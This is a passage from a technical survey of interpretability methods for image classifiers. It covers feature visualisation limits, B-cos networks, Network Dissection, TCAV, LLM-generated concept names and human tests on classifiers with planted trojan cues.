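| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
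| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex units, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range, where Theorem 1 gives half.

The result for weighted sums is unexpected, because nothing in a network is simpler than a single filter. Suppose one unit outputs its first pixel and another outputs 1 minus its second pixel. Both can have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but for two white pixels the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This result depends on limiting each pixel to a fixed range. If the algorithm instead fixes the sum of the squared pixels, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best image is a copy of the filter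 and reveals much more. The researchers mention this exception, but it does not extend to units in later layers, whose response is no longer a weighted sum of the pixels.

### Whether to demand a guarantee

The theorems concern the worst case. Any rule that works on one unit fails on some other unit, but training might rarely produce units on which it fails. The researchers argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. How often training produces such units is an open question, and the researchers note that answering it would require solving some very large problems in learning theory.

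This is why the theory doesn't contradict the experiments in which people used synthesised images to choose the right photograph more often than chance. The units tested may have happened to suit the way people read the images. The task also used photographs from the extremes, where the visualisations help most. The near-chance scores on less extreme photographs suggest that trained networks show some of the weakness the theory predicts, at least the two that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this way.

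A worst-case guarantee is too strict a standard for a researcher who is exploring a network and can test each idea afterwards, so average reliability matters more. An auditor, however, has to consider that the model's developer may have something to hide. Researchers have shown that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading while preserving its accuracy. Outside auditors, such as regulators, therefore can't rely on these images to check a model they did not train.

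*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods. Carter and colleagues did this when they saw a baseball in the Activation Atlas and followed it up by adding patches to real photographs.

The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. The team checked this with human scores for 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction from step to step. Units with straighter paths at the start had somewhat better scores (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). But this correlation weakened over the full 512 steps, and a measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with the scores. The researchers call this evidence very preliminary,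 and suggest that enforcing simpler behaviour through training or network design might make visualisations more reliable.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued more broadly for changing the model instead of the explanation. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users don't know where.

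Matching the model's predictions isn't enough either. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model never uses race.

Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the heat map for the class "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem.

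Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate. This is strong evidence for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, but a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

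### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, tried to do this for CNNs by changing the basic calculation. An ordinary unit's weighted sum depends on the length of the list of inputs x, the length of the list of weights w, and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two match perfectly in direction. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

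```
ordinary unit:  |w| × |x| × cos
B-cos unit:     |x| × |cos|^B × (sign of cos)
```

Suppose two inputs of length 10 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with a unit's weights, which have length 1. An ordinary unit outputs 9 and 3. A B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 8.1 and 0.9, so the poor match counts for much less. The B-cos unit can produce a high output only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of a class.

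For any one image, each B-cos layer is equivalent to a set of weighted sums, and these combine across layers so that the class score is exactly the sum of every pixel value times a single weight. The gradient gives a similar summary of an ordinary ReLU network, but it leaves out the learned constants and usually looks like noise. B-cos networks have no such constants in their layers, and their combined weights form a coloured picture of the parts of the image that count towards the class. Their input also includes the inverse of each colour value (1 − r alongside r, for example), so black pixels are not all zeros and can receive credit, which they can't in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

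Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, measured the cost in accuracy on ImageNet. To test the explanations, they arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive credit for each class fell on the right photograph. Spreading the credit evenly would score 11%. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

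| Network | Epochs | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Credit, Integrated Gradients on ordinary network | Credit, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 26.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 27.1% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 82.3% | 80.2% | 29.8% | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 23.1% | 69.6% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to five percentage points and is largest for ConvNeXt, the newest design in the table. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the longer training procedure for ordinary ConvNeXt networks. Much of the loss in the shorter runs seems to come from removing the constants. When ordinary networks also lacked them, the B-cos versions were more accurate in nine of eleven cases. Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well for older CNNs but less well for stronger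 ones.

The grid test clearly favours B-cos networks, although Integrated Gradients is a weak baseline and Grad-CAM also did well, with much coarser maps. But the test can show only whether an explanation credits the right photograph, not whether the network relied on the dog or on the grass behind it.

An exact sum can also omit an influence. Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 has weights of 1 and 0, and its inputs are 3 and 4. The length of the input is 5 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The summary gives all 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. But if the second input drops to 0, the length becomes 3, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3. The second input was reducing the output, which the summary doesn't show. B-cos explanations therefore show faithfully how one score adds up, but they don't reliably predict what would happen if the image changed.

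*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks into B-cos networks, which previously had to be trained from scratch. The method removes the constants, sets B to 2 and continues training. Compared with training a B-cos network from scratch, conversion reached the same accuracy 4.7 times as fast for DenseNet-121 and 9 times as fast for a small vision transformer. The converted networks' explanations scored about as well as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. The converted networks were also often more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from, though this comparison favours them somewhat because they had extra training. A converted CLIP remained competitive at classifying images without training on the specific classes.

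Conversion makes B-cos networks much more practical for developers willing to deploy the converted version. It is less useful to an auditor, because the extra training changes the weights. The explanations describe the converted network, which may rely on different cues from the one in use.

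## Network Dissection and TCAV, which measure named concepts

Network Dissection and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measure how a classifier relates to concepts that people have already named, such as lamps or stripes. Both leave the network as it is, whereas B-cos networks change the classifier to make it easier to explain. Network Dissection matches single units with labelled objects, and TCAV estimates whether a concept raises a class score. Both methods produce numbers, so researchers don't have to judge pictures by eye, but they must choose the concepts beforehand.

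### Matching units with labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) score each unit on how well it outlines a concept in photographs. They combined several existing data sets into Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

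The method names a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. This is the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the outline of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the score introduced earlier for comparing heat maps with radiologists' annotations.
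5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

```
IoU = (pixels in both mask and label) / (pixels in mask or label or both)
```

The method adds up both counts over all images that have labels of the same type before dividing. Here is a tiny photograph with a lamp along its right edge, and a threshold of 6:

```
activations       mask              label "lamp"
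1  2  8  9        0  0  1  1        0  0  0  1
0  3  9  7        0  0  1  1        0  0  0  1
1  0  2  1        0  0  0  0        0  0  0  1
```

The mask has four pixels and the lamp has three. They share two and cover five altogether, so the IoU for this photograph is 2/5, or 0.4. If a second photograph contains a five-pixel lamp that the unit misses, the two photographs together still have two shared pixels but now have ten covered pixels, so the IoU falls to 0.2.

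The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose lamps cover 0.5% of all pixels, the same share as a unit's mask. If the unit has an IoU of 0.04, less than 8% of its mask falls on lamps. That is far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but "lamp" would still be a poor description of the unit. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units get a name but not how networks rank against each other. This supports comparisons between networks more than the individual names.

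The small mask also limits the scores of common concepts. A colour that covers 15% of all pixels can score at most 0.5/15, or 0.033, so no unit could be named after it, however well the unit detected it.

To check the names, the researchers used an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. They showed online workers the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, break the results down by type of concept. The table covers only units that people could describe themselves:

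| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
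| Network Dissection names accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic names came closest to the human ones in the last layer. In the first layer, Broden's words for colours and textures often didn't fit. Some disagreements are hard to settle. For example, people described one fourth-layer unit as detecting windows, while the algorithm named it "chequered".

A check that uses only the strongest images has a blind spot, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate with a unit that responds to pets. Their six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the first three animals:

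| Proposed name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the activating images would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores for this problem by randomly removing half of the correct concept's labels in one test and adding wrong labels in another. A reliable score should fall in both. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed, including IoU, while judging only the strongest images failed. The 71% in the table therefore can't rule out names that are too general, although the IoU score used to choose those names does penalise excess generality.

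### Counts by layer and network

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and objects become common from the third. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar progression in VGG-16, a deeper CNN that they trained on 365 kinds of scenes. They used a mask covering 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and a segmentation network, rather than people, labelled the pixels.

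| Concepts matched in VGG-16 | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the last convolution | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Last convolution | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

One unit in the last layer came to detect aeroplanes, although none of the training labels named an object. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet from all the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). A unit can therefore be useful for detecting an object even if it outlines the object badly.

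Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by how many different concepts the units in their last convolutional layer matched. ResNet matched the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on images of places matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and VGG came first relative to the number of units. The ranking also fits poorly with the experiments in which people predicted a unit's response, where newer networks did no better than GoogLeNet. Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection treats agreement with a list of concepts as interpretability. The count measures how many of Broden's concepts a layer covers, which can be many even when most of its units are hard to interpret.

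Comparing counts of matched concepts is more convincing when the networks have the same design. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%) but greatly reduced the number of matched concepts. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced more matched concepts, but widening it further, to as many as 2,048, added few.

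Network Dissection can also track how the concept a unit detects changes during training. One unit detected roads at first and cars later. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on places, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Finding such changes by eye would mean looking through pictures for every unit at every stage.

### Rotating a layer's axes

Earlier work had reported no difference between single units and random mixtures of them, so single units might match concepts only because most directions in a layer do. Bau and colleagues tested this possibility by rotating a layer's axes.

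Take a layer with two units, one active for lamps and one for sky. A lamp produces the activations (10, 0) and sky produces (0, 10). Replace the units with their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of 2:

```
lamp:  (10, 0)  becomes  (7.1,  7.1)
sky:   (0, 10)  becomes  (7.1, -7.1)
```

The first new unit responds equally to lamps and sky, so it matches neither concept well. But the two units' values together still distinguish lamps from sky, and the next layer can recover the original values by reversing the rotation.

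The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. When they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A classifier can therefore be about as accurate when its units match far fewer concepts, so accuracy doesn't measure this kind of interpretability.

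The result agrees with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's observation that, in their synthesised images, random directions were interpretable less often than single units. One likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favours keeping different features in different units during training. But the experiment compares units only with random directions. Some carefully chosen directions may match concepts better than units do, especially where a layer stores features in superposition.

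### Whether named units matter to the classifier

A unit that reliably detects beds may still contribute nothing to the classifier's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a related question by ablation. They calculated each unit's class selectivity from its average activation for the class that activates it most (m_max) and its average for all other classes (m_rest):

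```
selectivity = (m_max - m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)
```

A unit that averages 6 for zebras and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. If selective units were especially important, removing them should have hurt performance more than removing other units.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them, or synthesising images for them, could mislead. They also cautioned that they had measured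 selectivity for classes, not features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

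Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity did not predict how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed, but found that it did predict the loss for the worst-affected class. Removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy on some class by over ten points. Picking the worst of 365 classes after the experiment probably exaggerates the smaller losses, because some classes will do badly by chance.

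The 2020 study of VGG-16 largely avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues used training photographs to rank the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by their importance to each class, then measured the effect of removing them on separate photographs. The first column of results is accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The second is accuracy on all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%:

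| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The test includes photographs of other scenes, so a network that labeled every photograph a ski resort would score only 50%. The 20 units therefore carry most of the last layer's evidence for the class.

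The evidence for the names is weaker. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all make sense for a ski resort. But the researchers chose these units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked up the names afterwards. A more direct test would be to remove every unit named "snow" and see whether accuracy fell most on snowy scenes.

The 2018 and 2020 results are compatible. A unit that detects snow may be active for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, which gives it low class selectivity even though it represents one clear concept. Removing it would greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes but barely change overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to most classes, others to only a few, and some to none.

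Ablating units one at a time can miss redundancy. If two units both detect beds, removing either one may do little harm, so both will look unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and cites experiments that removed several units together, which suggested that selectivity helps. Timing may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, so a trained network might be able to do without units that it needed while learning.

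### How TCAV works

Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for a concept. TCAV starts with a concept and asks whether it affects a class, without requiring any single unit to represent it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by example, so testing whether stripes matter for zebras takes a few dozen photographs of striped things:

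1. Run the striped photographs and a set of random photographs through the network, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the derivative of the zebra score along this direction. It measures how fast the score would rise if the activations became slightly more "striped".
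4. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative.

The derivative is the product of two lists of numbers, the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations and the concept vector. Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6):

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative towards stripes |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |
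| Second | (3, 0) | 2.4 |
| Third | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Fourth | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Stripes have a twelfth of the effect in the third photograph that they have in the second, but both photographs count equally. A high score therefore means that the concept raises the class score consistently, though possibly by very little. Like a gradient map, the derivative describes only the effect of a small change.

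Even a random set of photographs produces a direction. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

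A weak effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs differs significantly from 0.5. The repeated runs also change the random photographs but keep the same striped ones, so they can't show whether different striped photographs would change the result.

TCAV confirmed some expected links in GoogLeNet and Inception v3, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Synthesised images of dumbbells had already shown arms holding them. TCAV measured this link and showed that arms mattered for the dumbbell class, using only 30 photographs per concept from an image search.

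One medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a fairly high score for a type of aneurysm at grade 1, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network did often grade mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). A doctor who saw the result said she wanted to tell the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

### TCAV and heat maps on the same classifiers

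Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with heat maps on classifiers for which they had an approximate ground truth. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a picture of a cab might have the word "cab" at the bottom. They then trained four networks on data with different amounts of caption noise, from 0%, where every caption named the right class, to 100%, where a random word replaced every correct caption.

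A network trained on reliable captions could learn to use the caption, the picture or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it depended on how noisy the captions were. The TCAV scores for the "picture" and "caption" concepts closely matched these results.

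Fifty online workers then judged the networks from heat maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw maps from one network, trained with either no noise or 100% noise. In each of six tasks, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps and rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the network.

The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two heat-map methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

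This is strong evidence against reading such maps by eye, but the comparison between the methods isn't quite fair. TCAV produced a number while people interpreted the maps, so the comparison mixes a difference in method with a difference in how the results were read. Adding up the heat-map credit inside and outside the caption would have produced a number for the maps too. The study also didn't include Grad-CAM, whose smoother maps might have made it easier to separate a caption from the picture above it.

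Like the warned participants in the dog-breed experiment, TCAV users need to know which concepts to test. The researchers here knew to test for the caption because they had planted it themselves.

### Concepts that nobody listed and examples that mislead

With numerical measurements, researchers can cover every unit and thousands of photographs, compare networks, and test whether a result could be due to chance. But neither Network Dissection nor TCAV can find a concept that nobody has supplied, so they cannot reveal something unexpected, as the noodles beside the woks were.

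Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if people would understand it at once. Broden has no category for simple shapes, so InceptionV1's curve detectors would probably be labeled as some texture or object, or get no label. A single label also hides mixed responses. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets, but each gets only its best-scoring label. Because the mask keeps only the strongest activations, the label may not describe what causes the unit's weaker activations.

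TCAV accepts any concept that a user can illustrate, but the direction it learns captures whatever the examples have in common. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the examples showed suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a direction learned from photographs of female models, the top pictures showed women wearing neckties. Likewise, if most of the "striped" examples were animals, a high score for zebras might partly reflect fur.

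A TCAV score also depends on the comparison photographs. For many of their results, the researchers compared striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. This tests whether stripes matter more than other patterns, and the result can differ from a comparison with random photographs. The score is therefore hard to interpret without looking at both sets of pictures.

### Automatic names and concept maps

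A language model can write names for concepts instead of choosing them from a fixed vocabulary. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) first uses concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to find the channels that contributed most. For each channel, this method provides a relevance score, a heat map over the input image and a set of other images that illustrate what the channel responds to. GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, then names the pattern that the example images share, relates it to the input image and writes a summary.

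For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon with 86% confidence, the summary gave five concepts:

| Name written by GPT-4o | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Lizards | 40.62% |
| Elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% |
| Elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% |
| Rough, scaly texture | 8.60% |
| Circular holes or openings | 8.14% |

The list separates texture from shape, which a plain heat map can't do, and none of its concepts had to be specified in advance. It also points to a possible shortcut, because the leaves are not part of the animal.

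However, the precision of the percentages is misleading. They add up to exactly 100, so they seem to be shares among the five selected channels. The table doesn't show how much the layer's other channels contributed.

The names are based on a few strongly activating images, so the objection about pets and animals applies to them. The explanations also go further than the evidence. GPT-4o linked the "circular holes" channel to the lizard's eye. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, it named one channel after parallel wooden sticks, noted that the channel's heat map covered the French fries, and explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers. That may be right, but a language model can plausibly link almost any two objects. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the quality and helpfulness of the texts for eight images, but these ratings can't show whether the network used the fries.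 Covering the fries or ablating the channel would test that.

Researchers can also test a unit's name by using it to predict the unit's activations. In a method developed for language models in 2023, a model is given the proposed description and predicts the unit's activation on new inputs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, researchers have since used a version of this method for vision models. Correlation passed both of their label tests, and unlike a check of the strongest images, it penalises a name that also fits inputs to which the unit doesn't respond. They also say that the test images should differ from those used to write the name. The original version tested each description on a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs to save computation, which made the score fail.

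## Visual tools tested on classifiers with planted faults

Nobody knows every cue that an ordinary classifier relies on, so when an explanation points to something odd, researchers often can't tell whether the explanation or the classifier is wrong. They can avoid this problem by studying a classifier with a planted fault, a link it has learned between a visual cue and a wrong label. Because they know the cue, they can check whether an explanation leads people to it.

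### Scoring without a known answer

Researchers who study ordinary networks must use substitutes for the right answer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts how many explanations look plausible. VGG had the fewest of the networks compared, but the paper notes that this may be due to the linear maps in its method rather than VGG's reasoning. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses boxes and outlines around objects to stand for the regions that should matter. It acknowledges that nobody has checked its scores against known shortcuts, because labels for these are rarely available at scale.

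The substitutes also vary from paper to paper. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, found that every paper proposing a new method in one family of concept-based explanations also introduced its own measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared these measures.

### Twelve faults in one network

The hospital tags and written captions in earlier sections were planted cues too, but most of those tests gave people images that contained the cue or told them what to look for. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also tested whether people could discover a cue they had never seen. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 12 faults of three types. The success rate is how often the cue produced the wrong label:

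| Type of cue | Cue and wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on part of the photograph | Smiley (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star on a wallet (orangutan), strawberry on a red wolf (goose) | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole photograph | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jelly beans on a piggy bank (ruler), wood grain on a ladle (capuchin) | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (mobile phone), doughnut (spoonbill) | 31% to 43% |

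If the table names an object that carries the cue, the fault affects only photographs of that class; otherwise it affects any photograph. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 2.9 percentage points lower than before, so a standard test would have shown little sign of the faults.

Security researchers call such faults trojans or backdoors, and worry most about cues that people can't see. Casper and colleagues chose visible cues because they wanted to test tools meant for people to use.

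### Heat maps against an edge detector

A heat map can reveal a cue only in an image that contains it, so the team gave the heat-map methods an advantage by testing them on 100 photographs with a patch on them. They made maps with 16 methods, for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same patch faults, and scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask of the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

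Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, were not.

An accurate map can get a low score. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers about 8% of the image. If the classifier used only a quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's mouth, a map that marked exactly that quarter would have a correlation of 0.48. The score also favours methods that mark solid blocks, such as occlusion. But an engineer searching for the cue would want the whole smiley to stand out, and in most of the maps it didn't, even when the smiley was in the picture.

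### Reconstructing a cue that nobody has seen

The other methods synthesise images, so they need no photographs of the cue. They need only the class that the fault leads to, for example "cicada". Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own:

- Four versions of feature visualisation maximised either the class score or the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most raised it. Each did so with the Fourier parameterisation described earlier or with a small network that generates the image (a CPPN).
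- TABOR searches for a cue that triggers the class, with penalties on its size.
- An adversarial patch is optimised to produce the class wherever it lands on a variety of photographs.
- Robust feature-level adversaries are patches made by an image generator, so they look more like real things. The existing version adjusts the generator's internal activations for one patch at a time, and a new version retrains the generator to produce many.
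- SNAFUE, also new, looks through 265,457 natural images for those that activate the network in a similar way to the synthetic patches. It tries out the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best.

For each fault and method, 100 people saw ten images and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table averages the Casper and colleagues results for each type of fault:

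| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, class score | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, class score | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversary, adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
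| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier method, which produced the well-known images of InceptionV1, did no better than guessing. The CPPN version maximised the same class score but reached 37%, so how the image was built greatly affected what people could learn from it. The three methods that draw on realistic or real images did best on natural objects, where a strong prior towards ordinary things matches the answer.

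Combining the methods brought only a small rise, from 47% to 49%, which was not statistically significant. The methods' usefulness varied between faults. The retrained generator, for example, led 86% of people to the doughnut but only 1% to the fork. If people had seen only the most helpful method for each fault, they would have averaged about 72%. Choosing the best method afterwards inflates that figure somewhat, but it suggests that people who saw all the images often couldn't tell which ones to trust.

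For styles, people who saw all the images did worse than guessing. The images probably steered them towards wrong options, perhaps because most of these methods search for a local object rather than a texture across the whole photograph.

The team also tried replacing the participants with CLIP. CLIP's average confidence in the right option was at most 21% for any method, and the team concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

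### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat their 49%, in a competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 faults, and 100 people took the same kind of test. A second challenge was to name the cues of four more faults, all natural objects, by any means. This was closer to a real audit because nobody supplied a list of options. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the results:

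| Entry | Method | Place in the main challenge | Secret cues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | RFLA-Gen2, a retrained image generator | First, a new record | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | FEUD, a synthesised patch refined by a diffusion model | Second | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | TextCAVs, a list of words | Third | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation | Fourth | 3 of 4 |
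| Nguyen | SNAFUE | Not placed | 1 of 4 |

The secret cues were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which led to the labels "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that SNAFUE suggested a barrel for the drum and boxing gloves for the punching bag. These answers were wrong, but boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the classifier may well use them as evidence. The competition could credit entries only for finding the planted links, not natural ones.

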